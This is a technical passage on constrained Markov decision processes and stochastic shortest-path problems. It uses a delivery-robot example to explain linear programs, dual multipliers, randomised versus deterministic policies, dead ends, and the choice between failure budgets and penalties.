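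$$x_f = 0.9, \qquad x_c = 5, \qquad x_f + x_c = 5.9.$$

Both constraints hold exactly, since $0.495 + 0.505 = 1$ and $0.045 + 0.005 = 0.05$. The robot delivers its parcel in 95% of episodes. Under the optimal stationary policy, the robot goes fast with probability $0.9/5.9 = 0.153$ at every step.

The only deterministic stationary policy within the budget is "always careful", which takes 9.90 steps on average. Randomising saves 4 steps, or 40%, by using the budget that "always careful" leaves unused.

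### The price of the budget

Every linear program has a dual, a second program that has one unknown for each constraint of the first. Here the unknowns are a number $V(s)$ for each working state and a multiplier $\lambda_k$ for each budget:

$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{V,\, \lambda \ge 0} \quad & \sum_s \eta(s)V(s) - \sum_k \lambda_k d_k \\
\text{subject to} \quad & V(s) \le c_0(s,a) + \sum_k \lambda_k c_k(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)V(s') \quad \text{for all } s, a.
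\end{aligned}$$

The sum over $s'$ covers working states only. Schmalz and Trevizan point out that, for fixed multipliers, this is the program for an ordinary shortest path problem. In that problem, each unit of constrained cost $k$ adds $\lambda_k$ to the total cost, and $V(s)$ is the lowest total cost from $s$ onward. The last part of the objective subtracts each budget multiplied by its $\lambda_k$.

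Any numbers that satisfy the dual constraints give a lower bound on the cost of every feasible policy. To see this, multiply each constraint by $x(s,a)$ and add them all up. The flow equations turn the terms with $V$ into $\sum_s \eta(s)V(s)$, which gives

$$\sum_s \eta(s)V(s) \le C_0(\pi) + \sum_k \lambda_k C_k(\pi) \le C_0(\pi) + \sum_k \lambda_k d_k.$$

For the robot, the dual is to maximise $v - 0.05\lambda$ subject to

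$$0.55v \le 1 + 0.05\lambda, \qquad 0.101v \le 1 + 0.001\lambda.$$

The first inequality is for "fast" and the second for "careful". At the optimum both hold with equality, so

$$\frac{1 + 0.05\lambda}{0.55} = \frac{1 + 0.001\lambda}{0.101}, \qquad \text{which gives } \lambda = 99.8 \text{ and } v = 10.89.$$

The dual objective is $10.89 - 0.05 \times 99.8 = 5.9$, the same as in the original program. Both inequalities also hold with the rounded values $\lambda = 100$ and $v = 10.89$, so no policy within the budget takes fewer than 5.89 steps on average.

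The multiplier is the rate at which the average duration falls as the failure budget increases. Here it is 99.8 steps per unit of failure probability, so raising the budget from 5% to 6% shortens the average duration by about one step, from 5.9 to 4.9. The rate is constant for budgets between 0.99% and 9.1%. Below that range no policy is feasible, and above it the robot always goes fast, so a larger budget saves no more steps. If recovering a broken robot takes as long as 30 steps, the 5% budget is stricter than recovery time alone would justify, because it adds almost 100 steps for each failure it prevents.

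Solving the program for every budget traces the curve of best trade-offs between duration and failure. For the robot, this curve is a straight line from "always fast" to "always careful". With several conflicting aims the curve can be complicated, but *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2008) shows how to approximate it when the aims are probabilities of reaching different sets of states. This takes time polynomial in the size of the model and in $1/\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted error.

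The multiplier is also the failure penalty at which the optimum switches from "always fast" to "always careful". At a penalty of 99.8 steps per failure, both policies have a total cost of 10.89, and so does every policy that combines them. This penalty therefore can't replace the budget, because it makes the two actions equally good.

The right proportion comes from the budget itself. An optimal policy uses only actions whose dual constraint holds with equality, and it uses up every budget whose multiplier is positive. For the robot, both actions qualify, and the flow equation together with $0.05x_f + 0.001x_c = 0.05$ gives $x_f = 0.9$ and $x_c = 5$ again. Schmalz and Trevizan's algorithm has to take a similar last step. Once it has the best multipliers, it collects all the actions that are optimal at those prices and works out how to combine them. (Finding good multipliers in a large model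 is a separate problem.)

### How much randomisation a policy needs

The robot has only two actions to combine. In a model with thousands of states, the number of budgets limits how many states an optimal policy has to randomise in, and that limit is much lower than the total number of states.

If a linear program has an optimal solution, it has one at a corner of its feasible set. At a corner, the number of non-zero unknowns is at most the number of constraints other than $x \ge 0$. Without budgets, the program has one equation for each working state. Every state the policy visits has at least one non-zero unknown, so each has exactly one, and the policy is deterministic. Each budget allows one more non-zero unknown. With $K$ budgets, some optimal stationary policy therefore randomises in at most $K$ states.

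For example, suppose a dispatcher sends the robot to district A, B or C with equal probability. In each district, the robot can take a safe route, which never fails, or a shortcut. The table shows how each shortcut changes the average over all episodes.

| Shortcut in | Steps saved | Failure added (percentage points) | Steps saved per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.33 |
| B | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.20 |
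| C | 2.8 | 2.5 | 1.12 |

With a budget of 5%, the robot should start with the shortcut that saves the most steps per percentage point of the budget. It always takes the shortcut in A and uses the remaining 2 points in B, where it takes the shortcut with probability 0.8. This saves 6.4 steps, and the robot randomises only in B. The budget limits the average failure probability over all episodes, so the probability can be above 5% in some districts. It is 9% in A, 6% in B and zero in C.

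The same solution is a mixture of two deterministic policies. The robot draws one at the start of the episode. With probability 0.2 it draws the policy that takes only the shortcut in A, and with probability 0.8 the policy that takes the shortcuts in both A and B. On its own, the second policy would fail in 5.5% of episodes.

With $K$ budgets, a mixture of at most $K+1$ deterministic stationary policies is enough to achieve the optimum. The occupation measures of a finite model without traps form a polytope, a many-sided solid whose corners correspond to the deterministic stationary policies. Each budget cuts the polytope with a plane. Each corner of what remains lies in a face of the original polytope with at most $K$ dimensions, and every point in such a face is a weighted average of at most $K+1$ of its corners. Altman's 1998 paper, *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost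 criteria*, also presents a linear program that finds such an optimal mixture.

### Randomising at every step or once at the start

The delivery robot can reach its optimum by either method. Under "always fast" it takes 1.82 fast steps per episode, so the mixture must use that policy in $0.9/1.82 = 49.5\%$ of episodes to average 0.9 fast steps. In the other 50.5% the robot always goes carefully, which gives $0.505 \times 9.90 = 5$ careful steps when averaged over all episodes. The mixture therefore has the same occupation measure and expected costs as going fast with probability 0.153 at every step.

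Nearly half of the episodes are fast, but only 15.3% of the steps are, because careful episodes last much longer. If a programmer mistakenly made the robot go fast with probability 0.495 at every step, its failure probability would be 7.8%. With the opposite mistake, drawing "always fast" in only 15.3% of episodes, the robot would fail in 2.2% of episodes and take 8.7 steps on average.

| | Random choice at every step | One draw at the start |
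|---|---|---|
| Expected steps | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Failure probability before the start | 5% | 5% |
| Failure probability once the draw is known | No draw | 9.1% or 0.99% |
| Episodes longer than 20 steps | 2.4% | 6.0% |

Under the stationary policy, the robot always has a 5% probability of failing from now on while it is still under way. Under the mixture, this probability changes once the robot draws a policy. If it draws "always fast", the probability rises to 9.1%, nearly twice the budget. If the budget should protect each customer even after the draw, the designer has to apply it to each policy in the mixture separately, and only "always careful" meets it.

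The mixture is easier to implement. In a December 2025 paper on the geometry of occupation measures, Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau note that it needs only one random choice, after which the system follows a deterministic policy. Engineers can also inspect and test the two policies separately, and an observer who sees an accident can tell which one was in use.

### Why deterministic policies are harder to find

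Designers may want to avoid randomness altogether. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs*, add that randomised behaviour is hard to reproduce and therefore to debug, and that people often object to it in medicine.

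The linear program cannot require a deterministic policy, because an average of two deterministic policies is usually not deterministic. Under this requirement, the robot in the district example must take each shortcut always or never. Taking the best shortcut, in A, saves 4 steps and leaves 2 points of the budget, which is too little for either of the others. The robot does better by taking the shortcuts in B and C instead, which saves 5.8 steps and uses the whole budget.

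This is a knapsack problem, which means choosing the most valuable set of items that fits into a limited space. Randomisation makes the items divisible, so it is enough to rank them by value per unit of space. Without randomisation, each item must be taken whole or left out, so the choice in one district depends on the choices in all the others, and the number of combinations doubles with each additional district.

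Delgrange and colleagues turn this intuition into a short proof using the subset sum problem, which is NP-complete and asks whether some of the numbers in a list of whole numbers add up exactly to a target. In their model, the first step leads to state $i$ with a probability proportional to the $i$-th number, and from each of these states the policy can move to either of two end states. A deterministic policy thus selects the subset of numbers whose states it sends to the first end state, and the probability of reaching that end state is the sum of the subset divided by the sum of the whole list. If the constraints require this probability to equal the target divided by the sum of the whole list, finding a deterministic policy that satisfies them solves the subset sum problem.

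Two objectives are enough for this proof, and memory wouldn't help, because each episode involves only one choice. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) traces the hardness of finding deterministic policies under constraints to Feinberg (2000). Khonji (2023) notes in *A Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Scheme for Constrained MDPs* that the problem remains NP-hard even when the policy plans only two steps ahead.

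A constraint on reaching a target can make the problem hard for a different reason. *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* studies the problem of deciding whether any deterministic stationary policy that reaches a target with the highest possible probability also keeps the discounted cost below a given limit. The hardness proof is a reduction from the problem of finding a route that visits every point of a network exactly once. In the model built for the proof, a policy that returned to a state would repeat the same loop forever and never reach the target.

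These are worst-case results, and practical methods exist. Delgrange and colleagues use a mixed-integer linear program, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. They computed trade-off curves for 13 benchmarks and report that the approach can handle models with tens of thousands of states. Trying every deterministic stationary policy would have been impossible, since there were often more than $10^{10{,}000}$ of them.

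Approximation is another option when episodes have a fixed maximum length. McMahan's algorithm reverses the problem by minimizing the constrained cost of achieving a required value. It adds to each state the value the policy must still earn from there, so that the best choice in one state no longer depends on choices elsewhere. Rounding these values limits their number, and the running time is polynomial in the size of the model and in the inverse of the permitted error. The method handles only one constraint, and with two or more, even finding a deterministic policy that satisfies them is NP-hard.

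Khonji obtains a similar guarantee for models in which only a few states at any time can lead to the same future states. For a shortest path problem with no fixed end, Khonji suggests increasing the maximum length step by step until a feasible policy appears.

When the process can return to the same state, memory can replace randomness. Suppose the delivery robot goes fast on its second step and carefully on every other. On average, it takes 0.899 fast steps and 5.005 careful ones, for a total of 5.904. Its failure probability is 4.996%, so this deterministic policy is almost optimal. Another fast step much later, when few episodes are still running, would bring it closer to the optimum. However, Delgrange and colleagues observe that a deterministic policy may need an arbitrarily large memory to match a randomised one.

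### Infinite models

With infinitely many states or actions, the program has infinitely many unknowns, and sums over states become integrals. Proofs that an optimal policy exists then usually use the compactness of the set of occupation measures, which means that every sequence of policies has a subsequence whose occupation measures converge to the occupation measure of some policy.

In an absorbing model, compactness is equivalent to uniform absorption under the continuity conditions mentioned earlier. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau prove this for models in which the available actions form a compact set and the probability of moving into any given set of states changes continuously with the action. Under these conditions, the expected time that a policy spends in each state during the first $n$ steps carries over to the limit. Uniform absorption makes the expected time after step $n$ negligible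 for all policies at once when $n$ is large, so no time is lost in the limit. Uniform absorption therefore implies compactness.

In the earlier "climb" and "stay" example, which isn't uniformly absorbing, some expected time does disappear in the limit. As a policy switches from climbing to staying later and later, its expected length approaches 4 steps, but the limiting policy, "always climb", has an expected length of only 2. The other 2 steps are spent in higher and higher states as the switch gets later, so in the limit they aren't counted in any state.

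The rule that a mixture of $K+1$ deterministic policies suffices also extends to infinite models. Piunovskiy and Zhang (2024), in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state*, consider non-negative costs and allow policies with an infinite expected episode length. They first show that every corner of the set of finite occupation measures belongs to a deterministic stationary policy. This requires no continuity conditions. An optimal mixture of at most $K+1$ such policies then exists under three further conditions:

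- The set of actions is compact, the transition probabilities are continuous in a suitable sense, and the costs never jump upwards in the limit.
- At least one feasible policy has a finite primary cost.
- Every policy with an infinite expected episode length has an infinite total in at least one of the costs.

The last condition resembles the one for shortest path problems. Piunovskiy and Zhang's result therefore covers a model in which a robot can wait at a cost of 1 per step, although this model isn't absorbing. The condition fails if the robot can wait at no cost. Feinberg and Rothblum had already proved the result for absorbing models.

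In their December 2025 paper, Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau show that in a uniformly absorbing model with $d$ bounded rewards or costs per step, a mixture of at most $d+1$ deterministic stationary policies can reproduce all $d$ totals of any given policy, not just an optimal one. The result needs no continuity conditions. The objective counts as one of the totals, so a problem with $K$ budgets has $d = K+1$ and may need $K+2$ policies.

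Only some non-optimal policies need the extra policy in their mixture. Suppose the robot can also crash on purpose. The durations and failure probabilities of its three simplest policies then form the corners of a triangle. A policy whose totals lie inside the triangle needs all three in its mixture, while an optimal policy needs only two because its totals lie on an edge. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau also determine the smallest number of policies that can reproduce given totals.

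A similar result holds for policies that randomise at every step. *On the Feinberg-Piunovskiy Theorem and its extension to chattering policies* (Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau, 2025) shows that for any policy in a uniformly absorbing model, there is a stationary policy with the same $d$ totals that randomises among at most $d+1$ actions in each state. Such a policy is called "chattering".

Some infinite models need no randomisation. By the Feinberg-Piunovskiy theorem, deterministic stationary policies can achieve every combination of totals that any policy can if the model is uniformly absorbing and atomless. Atomless means that neither the initial distribution nor any transition gives a single state a positive probability. Suppose the robot's position on the road is a fresh random number between 0 and 1 at every step and has no effect on its chances. The rule "go fast if the position is below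 0.153" is deterministic, but it has the same expected costs as the robot's optimal randomised policy because the position supplies the randomness.

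## Handling models in which some policies never finish

If the search for traps finds states in which a policy can stay forever, the designer can often keep the total-cost model. If the robot can always get out and reach the goal, endless policies are avoidable, and the costs can rule them out. But some models have dead ends, which are states from which the robot can no longer reach the goal. Even the best policy may then leave the task unfinished, so the designer has to decide how much an unfinished task matters.

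### Costs that exclude endless policies

Suppose the delivery robot can wait at a cost of 1 per step, and write $x_w$ for the expected number of waits. The flow equation becomes

$$x_w + x_f + x_c = 1 + x_w + 0.45x_f + 0.899x_c.$$

The waits cancel out of the equation, so it holds for any number of them. But each wait adds 1 to the objective, so the optimal solution has none, and the robot still takes 5.9 steps on average.

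*Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Total Expected Cost Criteria* extends the linear program from transient models to models of any structure, provided that every immediate cost is strictly positive. Any loop in a solution then increases every total cost, so removing it lowers both the objective and the constrained costs.

The waiting robot again does not meet this condition because waiting has no failure cost. Dufour, Horiguchi and Piunovskiy (2012), in *The expected total cost criterion for Markov decision processes under constraints*, allow zero costs. They assume that the model satisfies continuity conditions and that the linear program has a feasible solution with finite cost. The program then has an optimal solution that is the occupation measure of a stationary, possibly randomised policy, and this policy is optimal for the constrained problem. The program may have other optimal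 solutions, but they agree with such an occupation measure only on part of the model.

When waiting is free, "always wait" is optimal with a total cost of 0, and its occupation measure is infinite. Setting $x_w = \infty$ and $x_f = x_c = 0$ does satisfy the flow equation, because both sides are infinite. A numerical solver, which works with finite numbers, can't return this solution. To see what it returns instead, add up the flow equations of all the working states:

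$$\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, p_{\text{end}}(s,a) = 1,$$

where $p_{\text{end}}(s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ ends the episode. Every finite solution therefore describes episodes that end with probability 1, and the solver again reports 5.9 steps. This is the right answer if the parcel has to arrive, but it isn't the optimum of the model as written.

### Phantom solutions

The flow equations can also allow movement in places where the robot never goes. Suppose the map contains two rooms behind a locked door. The robot can't enter them, but if it were in one room, its only action would take it to the other. Let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be the expected numbers of visits. Their flow equations are

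$$y_1 = y_2, \qquad y_2 = y_1,$$

so $y_1 = y_2 = K$ is a solution for every $K \ge 0$. Only $K = 0$ corresponds to anything the robot can do. The others are phantom solutions, which belong to no policy.

If each step in the rooms costs 1, minimisation sets $K$ to zero and no problem arises. If each step there earns a reward of 1, the objective becomes $x_f + x_c - 2K$, which has no lower limit, and the solver reports that the problem is unbounded. If each step there costs nothing, $K$ does not affect the objective, so the solver may return any value of $K$, and adding up all the visits would then give a meaningless average episode length.

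Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau give an example with two such states and show that it is typical. In an absorbing model, every solution of the flow equations is the sum of an occupation measure and an invariant part, a circulation whose flow into each state equals its flow out. The proof repeats the earlier substitution for the policy $\sigma$ calculated from the visits $y$, which leaves the remainder $y\,Q_\sigma^t$. If $y$ gives the visits of a real policy, this remainder shrinks to zero as $t$ grows. In the locked-room example, it stays at $K$ visits to each room, and this is the invariant part.

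The problem can't arise with a discount factor $\gamma < 1$, because a circulation $K$ would have to satisfy $K = \gamma K$, which is possible only for $K = 0$.

Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau also prove that three statements are equivalent in an absorbing model: there are no phantom solutions, the only invariant part is zero, and the set of solutions is bounded. A designer can therefore test for phantoms by maximising the sum of all $x(s,a)$ subject only to the flow equations. If the sum has no upper limit, the model contains phantoms.

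The repair follows from another of their results, that no policy ever visits the states in which an invariant part circulates. If one did, it could stay there forever, and the model wouldn't be absorbing. In a finite model, we can find the reachable states by starting with those in which an episode can begin and repeatedly adding every state that some action can reach from those already included. Deleting the unreachable states also removes every spurious solution.

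In a model with a continuum of states, each single state may have probability zero, so "reachable" needs a different definition. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau construct a policy that tries enough actions to reach everything that any policy can reach, and take the probability distribution of its state after a random number of steps. A solution of the flow equations is an occupation measure exactly when it assigns no visits to any set of states that has probability zero under this distribution. The proof requires the same compactness and continuity conditions as their earlier result on uniform absorption.

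Their later paper allows invariant measures to have negative entries, so the difference between any two solutions of the flow equations is also an invariant measure. For the robot, adding one fast step and removing 5.45 careful ones gives such a difference, because the flow equation still holds.

### Costs of either sign

A designer will at least notice a problem if the program is unbounded, but phantom solutions can also produce a wrong answer that looks normal. Suppose again that each fast step drains 3 units of charge and each careful step drains 1, and that the robot has an average battery budget of 7 units as well as its failure budget of 5%. Every policy within the failure budget uses at least 7.7 units on average, so no policy can satisfy both.

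Suppose the locked rooms now contain chargers, so that each step there takes the usual time and adds one unit of charge. The program then has an optimal solution with $x_f = 0.9$, $x_c = 5$ and 0.7 steps in the rooms. In the program, this solution uses exactly 7 units and takes 6.6 steps. However, the policy calculated from it never enters the rooms, so it uses 7.7 units and exceeds the budget.

Deleting unreachable states would fix this example, but it is no help if the robot can get into the rooms and then never leave. The phantom solution survives, because the program can still add a circulation without sending the robot there. (If the rooms also had an exit, real policies could come close to the same totals, for instance by entering in 1% of episodes and charging for 70 steps. The budget limits only the average.)

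*The Expected Total Cost Criterion for Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (Dufour and Piunovskiy, 2013) gives a condition that covers such cases. The model need not be transient or absorbing, and costs may be positive or negative. The condition is that the objective and each constrained cost must have a finite minimum when minimised separately over the solutions of the flow equations, without any budgets. An optimal solution of the full program then gives an optimal stationary policy with the same objective value. In the battery example, the charge used has no finite minimum, because every extra trip between the rooms lowers it.

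The proof splits an optimal solution into the part that the resulting policy produces and an extra part. If the extra part had a negative total in one of the costs, adding $n$ copies of it would give another solution of the flow equations, and that cost would fall without limit as $n$ grew. The condition rules this out, so the extra part has a total of zero or more in every cost, and the designer can drop it without exceeding a budget or worsening the objective.

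The full program can have a finite optimum and still give the wrong value. Dufour and Piunovskiy describe a process that starts in state 0 and stays there at no cost, so its true total cost is 0. The model also contains a chain of other states, numbered from minus infinity to plus infinity, along which a process would move up one state at a time. Each state $i > 0$ gives a reward of $2^{-i}$, so a flow of $M$ along the chain yields a total reward of $M$. A constraint limits $M$ to 1, so the program's optimal cost is $-1$, which no policy achieves. Without that constraint, the program would have no finite optimum.

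The condition also allows models in which some policies never finish. In one example, a landlord wants to sell a house and receives an offer every month, worth between £100,000 and £200,000. The house costs £500 a month when empty and earns £500 a month when let, but the landlord can't sell until the tenant leaves. When the landlord looks for a tenant, one arrives by the next month with probability 0.2, and a tenant leaves with probability 0.66. On average, the sale should take at most 24 months and upkeep should cost at most £10,000.

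The policy "never accept an offer" has an infinite expected duration, so the model is neither transient nor absorbing. The condition still holds because the seller receives the price only once, time can't be negative, and upkeep accumulates, since the house is empty more often than it is let. Starting from the lowest offer with no tenant, the optimal policy sells for an average of 167.1 thousand and uses up both budgets. It always accepts the two highest offers. It accepts the third highest, 160 thousand, with probability 0.31, and at the lowest offer it looks for a tenant with probability 0.82. In all other cases without a tenant, it waits. With two budgets, it randomises in two states, as expected from the rule for linear programs.

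If a landlord could find tenants more easily than lose them, never selling would bring an ever larger profit on upkeep. The minimum total upkeep cost would then be minus infinity, and the theory would no longer apply.

When there are infinitely many actions, Dufour and Piunovskiy also require the action set to be compact and the transition probabilities and costs to be continuous in the action. In their example of what can happen without these conditions, action $a = 1, 2, 3, \dots$ costs $2^{-(a-1)}$ and, with probability $2^{-(a-1)}$, earns a reward of 1 on the next step. The process then returns to its starting state. Any stationary policy repeats its actions forever, so its expected costs and expected rewards are both infinite and its total is undefined. A policy that remembers its past can use each action once, which gives expected costs of 2, expected rewards of 2 and a total of 0.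 Adding a free "do nothing" action as the limit of the others makes the action set compact, and the stationary policy that always chooses it also has a total of 0.

### Three ways to treat dead ends

So far, the robot has always had a policy that let it finish. Suppose instead that it may fall into a ditch, where its motors run forever at a cost of 1 per step. If every policy has some chance of ending up there, every policy has an infinite expected cost, and minimising that cost can't distinguish between them. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) defines three classes of problems with dead ends, called SSPADE, fSSPUDE and iSSPUDE.

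In a stochastic shortest-path problem with avoidable dead ends (SSPADE), the starting state is known and at least one policy reaches the goal from it with probability 1. Every policy that may fail to reach the goal must have an infinite cost from the starting state. Dead ends are then only states to avoid, and the problem keeps its usual objective. They still have infinite costs, so repeated updates over the entire state space don't converge. The designer has to restrict the calculation to states that a good policy visits.

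In an fSSPUDE problem, missing the goal incurs a fixed, finite penalty $D$. Kolobov and colleagues give the example of traveling to a concert in another city. A private jet would almost certainly arrive on time, but missing the concert loses only the price of the ticket, so a cheaper flight with a risky connection is the better choice.

Simply charging $D$ on entry to a dead end has an odd consequence. Suppose a state has a single action, which costs $\varepsilon(D+1)$, reaches the goal with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise leads to a dead end. Its expected total is

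$$\varepsilon(D+1) + (1-\varepsilon)D = D + \varepsilon.$$

This state is more expensive than a dead end, although the goal is still within reach. Raising $D$ doesn't help. Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the decision-maker give up in any state by paying $D$, which ends the episode. No state then costs more than $D$, and the optimality equation becomes

$$v(s) = \min\left\{D,\; \min_a \Big[c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')\Big]\right\}.$$

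Giving up acts as one more action, so the result is an ordinary shortest-path problem in which the episode can always end.

Suppose a failure also costs the delivery robot $D$. The robot then doesn't set out if $D$ is below 2. For larger $D$, it behaves as it did with a failure penalty, and switches from always fast to always careful at $D = 99.8$.

Some failures are too serious to trade against cost. Kolobov and colleagues give the example of climbing Mount Everest, where failure can mean death. In an iSSPUDE problem, the first aim is to maximise the probability of reaching the goal. The second is to minimise cost among the policies that achieve this maximum, counting only the episodes that reach the goal.

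The calculation has two stages. The first finds $P^*(s)$, the highest probability of reaching the goal from each state. It is 1 at the goal, and elsewhere it satisfies

$$P^*(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, P^*(s').$$

The second stage deletes all dead ends, where $P^*(s) = 0$, and every action that doesn't attain the maximum. It then replaces the transition probabilities by

$$\hat P(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{P(s' \mid s,a)\, P^*(s')}{P^*(s)},$$

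which are the probabilities of each move in an episode that eventually succeeds. What remains is a shortest-path problem without dead ends.

For the robot, $P^* = 0.990$ and only "careful" achieves it. A careful step reaches the goal with probability $0.1/0.990 = 0.101$ in the new model, so a successful episode takes 9.90 steps on average.

The first stage can go wrong when the robot can wait, because its equation is then $p = \max\{p,\; 0.5 + 0.45p,\; 0.1 + 0.899p\}$, and every number from 0.990 to 1 solves it. Updates that start from 1 would stay there, suggesting that the robot can't fail. Kolobov and colleagues avoid this by searching the best-rated actions for traps, correcting the values in those traps and then resuming the updates.

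Putting the probability of reaching the goal first can add many steps. Suppose the robot has a third action, "crawl", which reaches the goal with probability 0.01 and fails with probability 0.00001 per step. "Always crawl" takes 99.9 steps on average and fails in 0.1% of episodes. The criterion ranks it above "always careful" because its failure rate is 0.89 percentage points lower, even though it takes 90 more steps. The ranking would be the same if it took a million more.

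Kolobov and colleagues prove that a finite penalty $D$ gives exactly the same optimal policies as putting probability first, provided $D$ is above some finite threshold. The threshold is 99.8 for the basic robot and about 10,100 for the robot that can crawl. On 21 benchmark problems, a penalty of 500 was always high enough, and solving with a finite penalty was at least ten times faster. But they know of no principled way to choose $D$ in advance, and 500 would be far too low for the crawling robot.

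If the penalty $D$ for failing to reach the goal is below the threshold, it may not determine the success rate. In one example, one action costs 1 and reaches the goal half the time, while another costs 3 and always reaches it. With $D = 4$, both have an expected total cost of 3. An algorithm that minimises expected cost may return either, so the probability of success could be 50% or 100%.

### Counting the cost of failed episodes

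Ignoring the cost of unsuccessful episodes can also lead to strange choices. Suppose two routes both succeed 90% of the time. On the first, a trip takes 10 steps if it succeeds and 100 if it fails. On the second, a trip takes 12 steps if it succeeds and 1 if it fails. The first route is optimal under the iSSPUDE criterion because $10 < 12$, although it averages 19 steps over all trips, compared with 10.9 for the second.

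*Efficient solutions for stochastic shortest path problems with dead ends*, by Trevizan, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Thiébaux, studies a criterion that would pick the second route. The criterion still maximises the goal probability first, but according to *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026), it also counts the cost of a failed run until the goal becomes unreachable. A "give up" action then ends the run, so no further cost accumulates.

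### Limiting the failure probability directly

Any criterion that puts the probability of reaching the goal first may leave the robot slower than it needs to be. Otsubo (2024), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability*, instead minimises cost among all policies that miss the goal with probability at most $\varepsilon$. An episode counts as a miss if it never ends or if it ends at the depot, so a robot cannot avoid failure by giving up.

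Otsubo considers two objectives, the average cost of successful episodes and the average that includes the cost of failed ones. Combining the first with a failure budget creates an incentive to give up on slow episodes. A robot that always goes carefully but gives up after 31 steps misses the goal in only 4.6% of episodes, and the average length of its successful episodes falls from 9.90 steps to 8.7. The robot delivers parcels no faster than before, but the average no longer includes the slow deliveries. With the second objective, the average falls only to 9.5.

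To solve the problem, Otsubo replaces the probability of missing the goal with a discounted quantity,

$$L_\gamma(\pi) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t \ne \text{goal}).$$

Unlike the discounted failure cost discussed earlier, $L_\gamma$ never understates the failure probability, because it counts every robot still on its way as failed. Any policy with $L_\gamma(\pi) \le \varepsilon$ therefore has a true failure probability of at most $\varepsilon$. However, $L_\gamma$ is biased against slow policies. For "always careful", it is 10.0% with $\gamma = 0.99$ and 2.0% with $\gamma = 0.999$, while the true failure probability is 0.99%. With $\gamma = 0.99$, no policy for the robot would appear to meet a 5% limit.

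Otsubo solves the approximate problem as a game in which an opponent decides how much weight to give the objective and the constraint. The solution is a mixture of deterministic policies.

In a finite model with positive costs per step, the linear program can handle the second objective without this approximation. Give every state, including each dead end, a free "stop" action that ends the episode without a delivery, and require the expected number of arrivals at the goal to be at least $1 - \varepsilon$:

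$$\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, P(\text{goal} \mid s,a) \ge 1 - \varepsilon.$$

For $\varepsilon = 5\%$, the robot's solution again has 0.9 fast steps and 5 careful ones. For $\varepsilon = 20\%$, the robot stops before its first move in 12% of episodes and always goes fast in the others. These stops, like the deliberate crashes described earlier, use up a budget that is too large.

*An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability* uses expected utility instead. Its criterion prioritizes episodes that reach the goal over those that don't, without requiring the probability of reaching the goal to be as high as possible. However, the current state alone isn't enough to choose the best action, which the paper describes as a drawback.

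### A penalty or a budget

The choice of criterion makes a large difference even for the basic robot:

| Criterion | Optimal behaviour | Average steps | Episodes without delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty below 2 | Give up at once | 0 | 100% |
| Penalty between 2 and 99.8 | Always fast | 1.82 | 9.1% |
| Penalty above 99.8 | Always careful | 9.90 | 0.99% |
| Goal probability first | Always careful | 9.90 | 0.99% |
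| Failure budget of 5% | Combine fast and careful | 5.9 | 5% |

A penalty is appropriate when failure has a known price, such as the cost of a replacement robot. A budget is better when a regulator or customer has set an acceptable failure rate. They also respond differently to changing conditions. Suppose ice raises a careful step's probability of failure from 0.001 to 0.01 but leaves its probability of reaching the goal at 0.1. The always-careful and always-fast policies now both fail in 9.1% of episodes. With a penalty of 200, the robot switches from always careful to always fast, and its failure rate rises roughly ninefold without any warning. With a 5% budget, the solver reports that no feasible policy exists, and someone has to decide whether to send the robot out at all. If it must go, the designer can maximise the probability of reaching the goal instead.

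### How large a penalty guarantees the lowest risk

Designers who want the lowest possible failure probability, but whose software accepts only one reward, need to know how large to make the penalty for failure. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) propose a formula for shortest-path problems in which some end states are unsafe. They call a policy safe if, from every starting state, it minimises the probability of ending in an unsafe state.

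Their formula uses two properties of the model. The diameter $D_{\max}$ is the longest expected time to reach an end state, over all starting states and all deterministic proper policies, where reaching any end state counts. The controllability $C$ measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. For each pair of different policies, find the state from which their probabilities of a safe ending differ most. $C$ is the smallest of these differences over all pairs. If rewards lie between $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$, the reward for entering an unsafe state should be below

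$$\min\left\{R_{\min},\; (R_{\min} - R_{\max})\,\frac{D_{\max}}{C}\right\}.$$

The penalty must therefore be larger when episodes can last longer, because otherwise the optimal policy could be to fail early to save time. It must also be larger when policies differ little in safety, because a small reduction in risk then has to outweigh the same saving in time.

For the delivery robot, $D_{\max} = 9.90$ and $C = 0.990 - 0.909 = 0.081$. Each step has a reward of $-1$ and the end states have a reward of 0, so the formula gives $-122$. A smaller penalty would be enough. "Always careful" becomes optimal once the penalty exceeds 100.8, which is one more than the earlier 99.8 because the penalty replaces the reward of the step that fails.

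The formula gives a larger penalty because it has to work for every reward function in the given range. If fast steps cost 0 and careful ones cost 1, the robot would need a penalty of 122.1. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also state that any weaker penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe, whatever the rewards. The robot with its ordinary step costs is a counterexample, since a penalty of 110 is enough to make its optimal policy safe.

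A different problem arises when two routes are equally safe. Policies that differ only in which route they take have the same probability of ending safely from every state. Read literally, the definition then gives $C = 0$, and the formula provides no finite penalty, although one may well exist.

Calculating $C$ and $D_{\max}$ requires the ending probabilities and expected durations of all deterministic proper policies from all states. Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge that this is impractical for large models. Anyone who knows the model that well can also compute $P^*$ and find the safest policy without using a penalty.

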